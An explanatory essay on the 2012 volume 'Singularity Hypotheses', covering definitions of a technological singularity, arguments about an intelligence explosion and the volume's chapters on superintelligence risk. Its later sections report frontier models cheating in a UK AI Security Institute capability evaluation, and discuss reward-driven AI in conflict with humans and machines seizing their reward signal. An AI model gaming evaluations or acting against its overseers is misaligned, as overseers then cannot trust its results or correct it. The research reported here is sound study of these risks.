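# Amnon H. Eden and "Singularity Hypotheses: A Scientific and Philosophical Assessment"

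## Amnon Eden, the volume and its definition of a singularity

A technological singularity is a supposed turning point, often forecast for around 2045, after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. The term goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who, as his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, spoke of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in history. The novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the idea. By the late 2000s it had many followers and was widely mocked, often as "the rapture of the nerds", but it had no agreed definition. Authors differed on whether it meant the arrival of machines more intelligent than people or the enhancement of people themselves, and on whether it would take hours or decades.

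Amnon H. Eden, a computer scientist, wanted a version of the singularity hypothesis that researchers could test. He and three philosophers, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart, edited *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), in which advocates and sceptics answer one another. The book opens with an overview chapter, followed by nineteen essays, most of them with a short critical commentary by an invited author.

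Eden came to the subject from software engineering. Eden earned a master's degree in machine learning and a doctorate in software engineering at Tel Aviv University, then taught at the University of Essex from 2002 to 2015. Eden's research there was mostly on software design and formal methods, which specify programs mathematically so that one can prove things about them. Eden's publications include the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s first entry on the philosophy of computer science. After Essex, Eden became principal scientist of Sapience.org, a think tank founded in 2015 that advises policy makers on AI and similar technologies.

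### How the book came about

The book grew out of two conference tracks. Eden chaired the first at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Barcelona in July 2009. In the call for papers, *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies*, Eden invited empirical assessments of Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" (roughly, that technological progress speeds up because it builds on itself), along with work on the reliability of forecasts and the hazards of acceleration. At the second track, in Munich in October 2010, Eden (2010) presented an early list of the questions that the book's contributors later received.

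Carl Shulman, who had spoken in Barcelona, shared the Munich call with readers of LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk. In *Singularity Call For Papers*, he argued that good papers could "legitimate and cultivate the field" and so reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something as final), while poor papers could do the reverse. So at least one participant saw the tracks as a way for the field to gain standing. This matters when reading *The Singularity Controversy*, a later report for policy makers, in which Eden (2016) records that no participant argued for ignoring the risks of AI. People who thought the risks negligible had little reason to travel to Barcelona or Munich.

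In 2010 Eden, Søraker, Moor and Steinhart issued a call for essays, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, requesting about 7,000 words written for the scientifically literate non-specialist. They opened by asking whether an intelligence explosion (a process in which intelligent machines design better ones, each generation arriving faster than the last) is a genuine existential risk, or whether Alan Turing, Stephen Hawking and Alvin Toffler had deluded themselves. In the LessWrong thread *singularity nonfiction compilation to be written*, one commenter complained that the question was leading because anyone who doubted the risk had to start by contradicting Turing and Hawking. That's a fair complaint about the call, though the editors later recruited serious doubters. They also changed "Hypothesis" in the title to "Hypotheses".

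The finished volume has four parts:

- Part I (four essays) argues that superintelligence, intelligence far beyond that of any human, is probable in machines. The usual route runs through human-level AI, which matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks.
- Part II (five essays) takes up what such machines would value, and includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for AI designed so that its goals are good for people.
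- Part III (four essays) turns to enhanced humans and copied brains.
- Part IV (six essays) belongs to the sceptics.

Eden later called the commentaries a crucial contribution. Seventeen of the nineteen essays have at least one, and four of those have two. The chapter by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox and the one by David Roden have none, although Eden wrote that a commentary follows each essay. In Part IV the roles reverse, and Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky criticise the sceptics' essays.

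Springer's page for *Singularity Hypotheses* gives a copyright year of 2012, but the e-book came out on 3 April 2013 and the hardback ten days later, so readers will find the book under both years. That May, Eden, Callaghan and Miller (2013) were already calling for essays for a follow-up.

Eden describes the volume as the first peer-reviewed collection on superintelligence. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a collection, because the editors' overview cites an earlier discussion in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which the philosopher David Chalmers started with a 2010 paper on the singularity.

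### What the editors asked for

Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the overview chapter, argue that scientists cannot take any version of the idea on board until someone restates it as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture". Coherent means that one can say what the claim is without contradiction. Falsifiable means that some possible observation would count against it. To get there the editors sent contributors fifteen questions, among them these:

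- Could evidence refute or corroborate the hypothesis, and if so how?
- Is a singularity a sudden change, like a phase transition, or a long process, like one of Toffler's historical "waves"?
- What, if anything, is accelerating, and on which measure?
- What conditions are necessary and sufficient for an intelligence explosion, and how likely is one?
- Does it make sense to speak of several singularities, and can we learn from past ones?

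These questions are better than the one that opened the call for essays. The words "if anything" allow the answer "nothing", which some contributors more or less gave.

### Machines or people

The editors found that authors used "singularity" for two very different scenarios. In one, progress in computing leads to superintelligent software, typically through an intelligence explosion. In the other, people raise their own intelligence by biological or technical means (intelligence amplification, or IA) until their descendants are no longer human in the present sense. Some authors extend this second scenario to include whole brain emulation, in which a computer copy of a particular brain works as the original did.

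David Pearce, who also co-wrote the overview, gives the fullest biological version. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) expects "biohackers" to edit their own genes, starting with single genes and moving on to hundreds, using narrow AI to model the consequences. As they became smarter, they would make better edits, which would increase their intelligence further.

Pearce uses an example to show why the software is necessary. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but such mice also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. A person who made the same change might therefore want a second edit, to a gene that regulates pain, and the interactions multiply with further edits. Pearce concedes that proper long-term trials in humans would take decades and might be impossible. Waiting for them would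 slow the intelligence explosion, which is presumably why he relies on individuals who experiment without permission.

Pearce also doubts that the two scenarios would remain separate. If people use AI to modify themselves, and carry some of it in their bodies, then biological humans help drive the intelligence explosion rather than just watch it. The division is still useful for sorting the essays, because a reason to fear a machine with alien goals isn't a reason to fear more intelligent human descendants.

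### Acceleration and discontinuity

The editors group the two scenarios under one name because both involve acceleration and discontinuity, which they say "jointly offer necessary and sufficient conditions" for taking a manuscript to concern a hypothesis of a technological singularity. Strictly, this is a rule for sorting manuscripts, but Eden later calls it the definition, and it can be read as one. Read that way, a singularity hypothesis claims that some quantity is accelerating and that this leads to a discontinuity in human history.

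Acceleration, the easier half of the definition, means growth at an increasing rate in some quantity, which the editors let each author choose. Kurzweil uses computations per second per dollar, and others use economic output or the shrinking gaps between evolutionary milestones.

Discontinuity is harder, because ordinary acceleration never produces it. A quantity that keeps doubling every two years has no special point on its curve. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), explains that a literal, mathematical singularity would require growth faster than any exponential, with doubling times that shrink to zero. If the first doubling takes fifteen years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into thirty years, and the quantity becomes infinite at the end of them. The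 post's author knows of no theoretical reason to expect this of machine intelligence.

The editors don't expect it either. They cite Hirshfeld (2011), who insists in *Mathematical singularity and technological singularity* that the mathematical concept has no bearing on the technological one. Their model is the black hole, which they use for two separate comparisons. At the centre of a black hole, quantities such as density become infinite and so stop meaning anything; the editors suggest that an IQ score might likewise mean nothing when applied to a superintelligence. The event horizon is a boundary around the centre. Outside observers can see nothing past it, and nothing that crosses it returns. On this second comparison, people before the singularity cannot predict or understand what comes after it.

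The metaphor is weaker than it looks. In a note on black holes, the Institute for Advanced Study explains that physicists use "singularity" only as a manner of speaking. It marks the place where general relativity stops working, and they expect a better theory to find nothing singular there, so the infinity is a feature of the theory. If the comparison holds, a technological singularity might be only the point where present-day forecasting fails, which would reflect the limits of forecasters.

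### Two cases that strain the definition

The volume closes with *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012), an essay by the Harvard astrophysicist Eric Chaisson. Chaisson measures a system's complexity by its energy rate density, the energy that flows through it per second per gram of its mass. The Sun gives off 4 × 10³³ ergs a second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is 2 ergs per second per gram. For a 70-kilogram adult who eats 2,700 kilocalories a day, the figure is about 20,000.

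| System | Ergs per second per gram (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Milky Way today | 0.1 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Human body | 20,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Humanity as a whole today | 500,000 |
| People in the most developed countries | 2,000,000 |
| Jet aircraft | 30,000,000 |

Systems that appeared later in the fourteen billion years since the big bang tend to score higher on Chaisson's measure, and the curve steepens from stars to organisms to societies. Chaisson therefore accepts that there is acceleration on a cosmic scale, and even writes that a technological singularity, "viewed as an evolutionary milestone, is indeed near". But Chaisson also applies the word "singularity" to many other milestones, including the first stars, the origin of life and the birth of language, and sees no reason to rank the coming one above them.

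The editors conclude that Chaisson accepts acceleration and rejects discontinuity, so Chaisson's "singularity" is not one in their sense. But their definition may not separate the two uses of the word. Chaisson denies that the coming change is unique or supremely important in cosmic history, yet allows that it may be central, even threatening, to beings on Earth. Chaisson also holds that we cannot tell from the data whether machines will overwhelm us, merge with us or live alongside us. A turning point in human history whose outcome nobody can foresee is what the editors meant by a discontinuity. To exclude Chaisson, they need a stronger meaning that they never wrote down, something like "a break greater than any before it".

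Theodore Modis, a futurist and a sceptic about any singularity, disputes the other half of the definition. In a commentary printed after Chaisson's essay, Modis calls Chaisson's measure the best attempt to quantify complexity that Modis has seen, but objects that nobody will believe a jet engine is a thousand times more complex than a mammal, or cycling ten times more complex than playing the violin. Chaisson's own figures make cycling only four times more complex, but the objection still holds. Modis also sees the curves for society and for machines beginning to flatten, and infers that growth in complexity will soon slow. If so, even the acceleration that Chaisson concedes is temporary. The first objection seems stronger. A measure that ranks a fighter plane above its pilot probably tracks power more than complexity, and Chaisson acknowledges that it has little bearing on intelligence.

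Alvin and Heidi Toffler (*Future Shock*, 1970) create the opposite problem. They observed that the output of advanced societies was doubling every fifteen years and that the doubling time was shrinking. They also argued that the move from factories to knowledge as the main source of wealth was a greater break than the industrial revolution, comparable to the passage from barbarism to civilisation. The editors write that the Tofflers found both acceleration and discontinuity. Read literally, the definition therefore counts the shift to knowledge work as a technological singularity, even though it requires neither thinking machines nor enhanced humans, and few people on either side of the debate would accept that.

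### The third condition

Eden's 2016 report corrects the 2012 definition by adding a third feature, superintelligence, to acceleration and discontinuity. Eden explains in a footnote that the 2012 chapter had left it out because the editors took it as implied. The addition excludes the Tofflers' knowledge economy and any other economic upheaval, however dramatically described. It also fits the volume better, since both of the editors' scenarios end in some kind of superintelligence. Oddly, Eden still cites Toffler in the same pages to illustrate acceleration and discontinuity.

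The repair brings a difficulty of its own. Eden now explains discontinuity *through* superintelligence: we cannot see past the event horizon because minds so far above ours will be at work behind it. If that is right, superintelligence guarantees discontinuity and the two conditions are not independent. Yet in the same report Eden describes Chaisson as someone who accepts superintelligence and rejects discontinuity, a position that Eden's own account makes impossible. (It's doubtful that Chaisson accepts superintelligence anyway. Chaisson expects something more complex to supplant humanity, and warns that more complex need not mean more intelligent.)

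Neither version of the definition specifies how fast the change must be. Pearce's chapter considers what would happen if parents merely chose better genes for their children, generation after generation. He describes this as an accelerating process that ends in posthuman superintelligence and amounts to a "momentous discontinuity", so it meets all three conditions. But it would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and Pearce says it is "not a Biosingularity". Pearce, one of the four people who wrote the 2012 definition, evidently also required the change to be fast. Eden's report mentions singularities "by the mid-21st century", but as a description of the accounts under study, not as a condition of the definition.

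Evidence can refute a claim of acceleration once an author names the quantity, because that quantity can be measured. "Discontinuity" is harder to refute as the editors leave it, because they don't specify what must jump or by how much, and they allow the jump to take anywhere from a few hours to several decades. If it means that nobody can predict what follows, a single good forecast of the aftermath would refute it, but only after the event. Advocates make such forecasts freely. The editors report the expectation that posthumans will conquer ageing, disease and death, which is hard to reconcile with describing the singularity as an event horizon beyond which nothing can be predicted.

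The overview contains a test case for the definition. Around 1900 the American writer Henry Adams measured technological progress by the coal that society burned, worked out a formula for the length of each historical phase, and predicted a singularity in about 2025. That year has passed. A historian could easily check Adams's coal figures but couldn't decide whether the singularity occurred, because the definition doesn't specify what would count as its absence. By contrast, a claim that world output will double within a single year before 2050 could be refuted. The philosopher David Thorstad devotes a section of *Against the singularity hypothesis* to formulating the hypothesis before he argues against it.

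## The arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

Popular forecasts of a singularity mostly extrapolate trends. Eden and colleagues set out the reasoning behind them in four steps, which they call the Argument from Acceleration:

1. Technological progress has been accelerating for a long time.
2. There are good reasons to think that it will go on accelerating for at least several more decades.
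3. If it does, technology will become powerful enough to transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies.
4. So this transformation will probably happen.

Critics who dispute a premise mostly go for the second.

### S-curves and their ceilings

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth is never exponential for long but follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling. In the standard version, a quantity x grows at the rate r·x·(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling and r is the relative growth rate when x is far below K. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is 99% of what a pure exponential would give. It falls to 50% at half the ceiling and to zero at the ceiling.

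We therefore can't use early data to tell the two curves apart, because the noise in almost any real series hides a 1% difference in growth. A smooth exponential doesn't justify either the enthusiast's conclusion that there is no ceiling or the sceptic's conclusion that the ceiling is near.

Kurzweil holds that many technologies are now at the "knee" of their curves, where growth begins to transform society. Modis replies that a process cannot have such an effect until it reaches about a tenth of its final size, just as a tree seedling below that size may still be eaten by rabbits. So if we are at the knee, only about a tenfold increase remains.

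Modis's argument depends entirely on the rule about a tenth, which rests on three cases: American oil production, transistors per chip and world population. He chose where to put each knee, and he forced the transistor curve to level off by the late 2020s before reading the percentage from it. His population figures show that a curve can fit the data well and still reveal little about the ceiling. An S-curve fitted to the years 1900 to 2009 stays below 10 billion people until 2100, while one fitted to the last two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion. Modis warns that the larger figure could be wrong by 75%, but even then the two differ more than fortyfold.

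His forecast for internet use was too low. In 2005 he concluded that use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, and that use outside America and the European Union would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, with further growth only after a long pause. More than nine in ten Americans are now online, as are about two-thirds of people worldwide.

Modis did better with a test that covered the history of the universe. He listed 28 milestones, from the big bang to the internet, and fitted both an accelerating curve and an S-curve to them. The accelerating curve put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. The S-curve put the next one in 2033. The accelerating curve was plainly wrong, but if generative AI counts as a milestone, it arrived about a decade before the S-curve's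 date.

In a commentary on the essay, Kurzweil objects that most of Modis's examples have nothing to do with Kurzweil's thesis, which concerns only information technology. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. But when one reaches its limit, he says, another takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so calculations per second per dollar keep growing exponentially. He adds that software improves too. One planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

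Modis had anticipated the point about successive technologies by arguing that a chain of small S-curves can add up to a large one with its own ceiling. Kurzweil dismisses this as irrelevant, but he too accepts a final ceiling, set by the physics of computation, and puts it trillions of times above the present level. So they disagree about how high the ceiling is. If Kurzweil is right, no measurement made today could detect it. But physics sets only an upper limit. Cost or engineering could stop the trend much sooner, and the long record of past growth that Kurzweil cites can't rule that out.

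In a shorter commentary, Vinge asks the better question of how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. Progress can level off and still be enough for a singularity, as long as it levels off above the required amount. Neither Modis nor Kurzweil can settle this by fitting curves to hardware.

### The slowdown hypothesis

The cognitive scientists Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti doubt that AI research itself is speeding up. In *The Slowdown Hypothesis* (2012), they argue that each success in imitating the mind reveals further abilities that researchers must imitate. In 1959, for example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the brain's first visual area that respond to lines at particular angles. This looked like a first step toward artificial vision, but researchers later learned that the area handles only a small and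 relatively simple part of vision.

Plebe and Perconti model this. They add up how far machines fall short of the best performance across all the abilities under study. Each shortfall shrinks over time, but every few years a fraction of the research fields gives rise to new ones, each with a large shortfall. The total shortfall grows without end in their first version, but it hovers around the same value for a century in another version where later discoveries matter less.

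Plebe and Perconti acknowledge that their model's total is, oddly, lowest at the start, when researchers know least. It measures the distance to a target that moves further away as people learn more about it, so it can rise while machines steadily improve. The model also treats abilities as separate projects, though Plebe and Perconti mention that one new approach, such as neural networks, can sometimes advance many fields at once. That exception turned out to be the main way AI advanced. Large language models are neural networks that learn grammar, translation and programming through the same training. Plebe and Perconti also wrote that no artificial system could design a new algorithm, but in 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found new ones for multiplying matrices.

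Yudkowsky argues that evolution is evidence against sharply diminishing returns in intelligence from extra effort. If returns diminished that way, he says, evolution should have needed far longer to get from *Australopithecus* to humans than from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, but it needed far less time. He says that a roughly constant evolutionary pressure produced increasing results, and that technology shows a similar pattern. The evolutionary argument has some force, but the technological one is weaker because the number of people working on technology has grown enormously, and output can rise with effort even when returns are diminishing.

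In the same reply, Yudkowsky says that exponential theories of progress are probably wrong and that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, has already broken down. He still expects an intelligence explosion, which doesn't depend on the trend continuing.

### An argument from feedback

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at all such activities could therefore design a still better machine, and so on. This argument would apply even if progress had been slow and steady until the first such machine.

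Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the volume's fullest version. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), they defend three claims:

- There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
- If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
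- An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

They explicitly avoid assuming that Moore's law will continue, that better hardware brings better software, or that AI progress will accelerate. They think that human-level AI can come about in several ways, including brain emulation, and that people underestimate how likely an outcome is when it can happen in many ways. They list the end of Moore's law among the things that might delay AI, along with running out of easy discoveries and societal collapse.

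They use a simple model for the first claim, in which a weighted coin decides each year whether AI arrives. If the chance were 10% a year, the probability of 56 years without success since the field's founding conference in 1956 would have been only 0.3%. The record is therefore evidence against a very high annual chance, but it barely helps in judging whether to expect AI in two hundred years or two million. Muehlhauser and Salamon conclude that there is a "significant probability" of AI this century and admit that this isn't a scientific claim. They also give weight to two theoretical designs for an ideal learner, AIXI and the Gödel machine, neither of which led to today's leading systems. Massive datasets, which they list among the possible accelerators, proved much more important.

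The second claim rests on advantages that a machine would have over a brain:

- **Size.** A skull holds 85 to 100 billion neurons, but a machine could fill a warehouse.
- **Speed.** Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and software can move to faster hardware.
- **Long chains of reasoning.** Neurons fire so slowly that a brain can't quickly perform a computation with more than about a hundred successive steps.
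- **Copying.** Once one AI has learned a skill, its owner can copy it onto every available computer.
- **Editing.** Engineers can change one part of a digital mind and measure the effect.
- **Shared goals.** Copies that want the same thing avoid many of the disputes that hamper human organisations.
- **Rationality.** A machine could follow the best plan however tedious it was.

These advantages make superhuman AI plausible, but they don't show that it would come quickly. Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that feedback would speed up progress, because once AI is better than people at designing AI, each improvement also makes it a better designer. This doesn't require a single machine to rewrite itself, since one AI can design another or many can work together.

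They add a point about bottlenecks from the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose that machines do some fraction of the research instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. If the fraction rises from 50% to 51%, research goes from 2 times its original speed to about 2.04 times. If it rises from 98% to 99%, research goes from 50 times to 100 times. At 100%, people no longer limit the speed. Feedback could therefore look modest until shortly before machines do all of the research.

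Hanson also wrote the commentary on their chapter, and he does not dispute this mechanism. He argues that human capacity has grown at an increasing rate throughout history, with jumps from primates to humans, then to farming, then to industry, and that faster change always sets older generations against more powerful successors with different values. He thinks it hardly matters whether those successors are machines. His objection applies more to the chapter's third claim, about danger, than to its second. If anything, his account of history makes another jump in the growth rate seem less strange.

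### Loosemore and Goertzel on the bottlenecks

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2012), Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel assume an AI that already has roughly human abilities and understands its own design well enough to work in an AI laboratory. They define an explosion as a rise from there to 100 or 1,000 times the human level, where AI would make discoveries that many times as fast as people do. They would count even a rise that took a century as an explosion of sorts.

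They answer a list of possible limits drawn up by the futurist Anders Sandberg:

- **Money.** Any government or company that saw such an AI would invest heavily, whatever the state of the economy.
- **Slow experiments.** Companies complain that scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. More intelligence would also find quicker experiments.
- **Complex software.** If the AI can't improve its software, it can develop faster hardware.
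- **Scarce hardware.** An AI that needed a supercomputer would be hard to copy at first, but this would only delay the explosion.
- **Communication limits.** Signals in the brain are so slow that electronics could speed them up a thousandfold before bandwidth or the speed of light became a problem.

The replies on money and communication are convincing, but the one about experiments is weaker. It shows that scientists are the scarcest input now, though once they become plentiful, something else will be scarcest. Loosemore and Goertzel say this next limit lies "further up the road" and that there is no solid basis for guessing where. Yet their prediction of a thousand years of science in one year assumes that the speed of experiments doesn't become a significant factor.

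Their fallback on faster hardware also has a drawback, because it makes the explosion depend on large further gains in speed and so brings back part of the Argument from Acceleration. In an online version of the essay, Loosemore (2011) promised a "clear refutation" of the sceptics, but the book's phrase, "a clear counterargument", fits better.

The futurist Peter Bishop questions whether an AI would understand its own design. He notes that humans don't understand theirs, and that an AI built as a neural network might not either. He was right that such systems would be opaque, but engineers improve neural networks without understanding them in detail, and AI systems can help by writing code and running experiments. Self-understanding is therefore probably not the "absolute prerequisite" that Loosemore and Goertzel call it, which makes feedback easier to start. Bishop expects machines to keep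 developing after the first human-level AI, but answers "Who knows?" when it comes to whether that development would be explosive.

### What the returns decide

A simple equation shows what Bishop's question turns on. It is only an illustration and comes from none of these authors. Let I be the intelligence of the best AI, measured by how much research it can do in a year, and suppose that AI does all the research on its successors:

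dI/dt = c·Iᵖ

The left side is the speed of improvement, c is a constant, and p describes the returns to self-improvement. Doubling the AI's intelligence doubles the speed of improvement if p is 1, quadruples it if p is 2, and raises it by only about 41% if p is 0.5. Each case in the table starts at I = 1 with a growth rate of 10% a year.

| Returns | After 5 years | After 9 years | Time to reach 1,000 |
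|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 612 years |
| p = 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 69 years |
| p = 2 | 2.0 | 10 | just under 10 years |

When p is above 1, the solution becomes infinite at a finite date, which in this example is the end of year ten for p = 2. When p is 1, growth is exponential, and when p is below 1, it is slower than exponential. Feedback is present in all three cases, so its existence doesn't prove that an explosion will occur. After five years an observer could barely tell the cases apart. No real quantity becomes infinite, and a ceiling like Modis's K would eventually limit growth. If the constant c were large enough, even ordinary exponential growth could reach 1,000 within months.

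In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad calls advocates' assumptions about growth rates "undersupported". He criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calculates how fast a system improves by dividing the effort put into improving it by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Bostrom suggests that intelligence has doubled every 18 months, and infers that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to the system's power. If the AI also supplies the effort, in proportion to its own intelligence, the two effects multiply and the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of its intelligence, so p is 2.

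Thorstad replies, according to a *Summary* of the paper, that hardware improved at that rate, not intelligence. Fifty years of hardware growth brought much slower gains in intelligence, with diminishing returns, so recalcitrance has been rising. This is a good objection to Bostrom's inference, because doubling computing power doesn't double intelligence. But it doesn't show that p is below 1, since that depends on how one measures intelligence. If each extra point on a test requires ten times as much computing power as the last, returns look poor. They may look much better if the last few points let a machine do research that it couldn't do before.

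In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author respond to recent philosophical critics of the singularity hypothesis. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. For the strong version, they cite evidence on progress in machine learning and model the conditions for rapid growth. Their default assumption is that doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers.

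A reader disputed that assumption in the discussion below the announcement, arguing that identical copies share the same blind spots and that five copies of ChatGPT don't produce ideas five times as good. The co-author answered with the example of Ava, an imaginary researcher at a top laboratory. Copies of Ava could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring must settle for less and less talented people. This answer is persuasive for the first few copies but a guess for the millionth, which matters because p falls if copies add less and less.

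Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops, which work through better software, better chip designs and the production of more chips. The loops have different time lags. New software can spread in days, while a chip factory takes years to build, so using a single value of p for the whole process is a simplification.

### Measuring feedback at Anthropic

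The contributors to the 2012 volume had no AI that could do much AI research, so they argued from brains, evolution and economic history. Evaluators can now look inside an AI company for signs that AI is speeding up AI development. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has done so at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

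Such an acceleration is hard to measure. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. METR also thought the company's argument did not account for the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI took over the research completely.

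Even a reliable measurement would not settle whether feedback leads to an explosion. If research at a company doubled in pace, that could mean that returns are above 1 and growth will keep speeding up. It could also be a single gain from handing work to machines. By the bottleneck arithmetic above, research would double in speed if machines did half the work instantly, and would then stay at that speed until they took over more.

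METR's staff disagree about how much the remaining human work slows research. Thomas Kwa treats work other than coding as a possible bottleneck in an analysis that some colleagues dispute. A reader of the analysis argued that if such work took half of researchers' time and nothing could substitute for it, output could at most double, even if coding took no time.

To distinguish a lasting acceleration from a one-time gain, one would need to know whether a more capable model speeds up research more than a less capable one that does the same share of the work.

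## The chapters on the dangers of superintelligence and their critics

Even a very fast intelligence explosion would be harmless if the resulting machines did what people wanted, so expecting the disaster that Muehlhauser and Salamon warn of requires a reason to think they wouldn't. The volume's contributors point to training by reward, the difficulty of saying what people value, the subgoals that come with almost any goal, and the incentives of investors. Some of their critics dispute these reasons. Others object mainly to how a chapter frames the subject, which doesn't show that the danger is any smaller.

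### Reward

Itamar Arel, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, expected human-level AI to combine deep learning and reinforcement learning. Deep learning would turn raw observations into a picture of the world. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to repeat actions that earn it a numerical reward, would then select the machine's actions. Developers of today's leading models use both techniques. In *The Threat of a Reward-Driven Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence*, Arel (2012) concludes that conflict between humanity and a machine built this way is inevitable.

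The argument starts with how the machine values the future. The usual method adds up expected rewards and gives later ones less weight. Arel thinks this makes distant events count for too little, and proposes adding up surprises instead:

value = expected sum of (rₖ − ρₖ)

Here rₖ is the reward at step k, and ρₖ is a running average, which Arel updates by the rule ρₖ = (1 − α)ρₖ₋₁ + αrₖ. Suppose α is 0.1, the average is 10, and the reward jumps to 20 and stays there. The surprise is 9 at the first step, 8.1 at the second and about 3.5 at the tenth. The machine adapts to the higher reward, much as people get used to good fortune, and has to look for something better. Arel infers that it will strive without limit and that humans will too often be in its way.

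The formula doesn't support "without limit". The surprises add up to (1 − α)/α times the total rise in the average, which here is 9 × 10 = 90. If the reward has a maximum, so does this sum, and a machine that already earns the maximum can only try to keep it. It might still do harm to protect its reward, but Arel needs the further premise that harming or disobeying people is a good way to earn or keep reward.

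In a commentary, the computer scientist William Rapaport objects to the word "inevitable". He says that people also try to maximise their well-being and have found ways to limit the resulting dangers. He adds that we could negotiate with a truly general intelligence, because it would have to use language and reason consciously. The comparison with people answers Arel's premise, because it shows that reward-seeking alone needn't lead to war. The argument about negotiation is weaker, because negotiation works best when each side needs something from the other, and a far stronger machine might need nothing from us.

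Today's models can hold the conversation Rapaport wanted, but they still break rules. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In the cyber tests, models had to find a hidden "flag" while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and, among OpenAI's models, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When users challenged the models, fewer than half said that breaking the rules was wrong, according to CyberScoop.

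Arel was right that a system trained to score well may exploit the gap between the score and what people meant it to measure. But each of those four models kept to the rules in more than 85% of its runs, which is evidence against the idea that such cheating is inevitable. AISI's researchers also found that cheating didn't rise with capability, and they suspect that it comes from how developers train the models, which developers can change. Still, a more capable model can do more damage when it cheats, even if it cheats no more often.

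Arel suggests capping a machine's computing resources and reducing public fear through education, but admits that a cap would be hard to enforce. In a 2013 review of the book, the blogger behind Bayesian Investor raises two questions that Arel doesn't answer in the chapter: how anyone would stop a capped machine from offloading its thinking to other systems, and why less fear would be desirable if the danger is real.

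### Values

In *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm (2012) doubt that a pure reward-maximiser is the machine to worry about. It might seize control of its own reward signal, and because it has no model of itself, it might never become superintelligent. They instead consider a machine whose goals concern the state of the world, and ask whether anyone could write down good goals for it.

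They imagine a "Golem Genie", after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as told. It will return in fifty years, and you must then give it a moral theory, which it will enforce literally, everywhere and for ever. The obvious candidates turn out badly:

- **Maximise pleasure.** The genie might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one very pleasant experience.
- **Minimise suffering.** It could painlessly kill everyone.
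- **Satisfy desires.** It could rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground.
- **Never harm humans.** Sometimes every available action harms someone, and "harm" itself needs a definition.
- **Learn ethics from examples.** It might pick up a coincidental pattern in the examples.

They add evidence that people don't know their own values. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive face from two photographs, and the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Very few noticed, and the rest happily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. If people can be this wrong about a choice they made moments ago, a programmer can't get a reliable list of values by asking them.

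Muehlhauser and Helm therefore suggest that the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. They hope such reflection would make people's values simpler, more consistent and more alike. They admit they don't know whose values to start from or how far those values would converge.

The philosopher Jordi Vallverdú replies that there is "not a single concept, line or idea related to ethics" in the chapter that he can accept. He holds that every community has its own moral code and that no universal one exists. He also thinks that ethics depends on having a particular kind of body, so machines with different bodies would have their own ethics. These objections do not refute the chapter's main premise. Specifying values is harder if none are universal, and Muehlhauser and Helm already fear a powerful machine with an alien ethics. The objections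 do weaken their remedy, because values that rest on different foundations may never converge.

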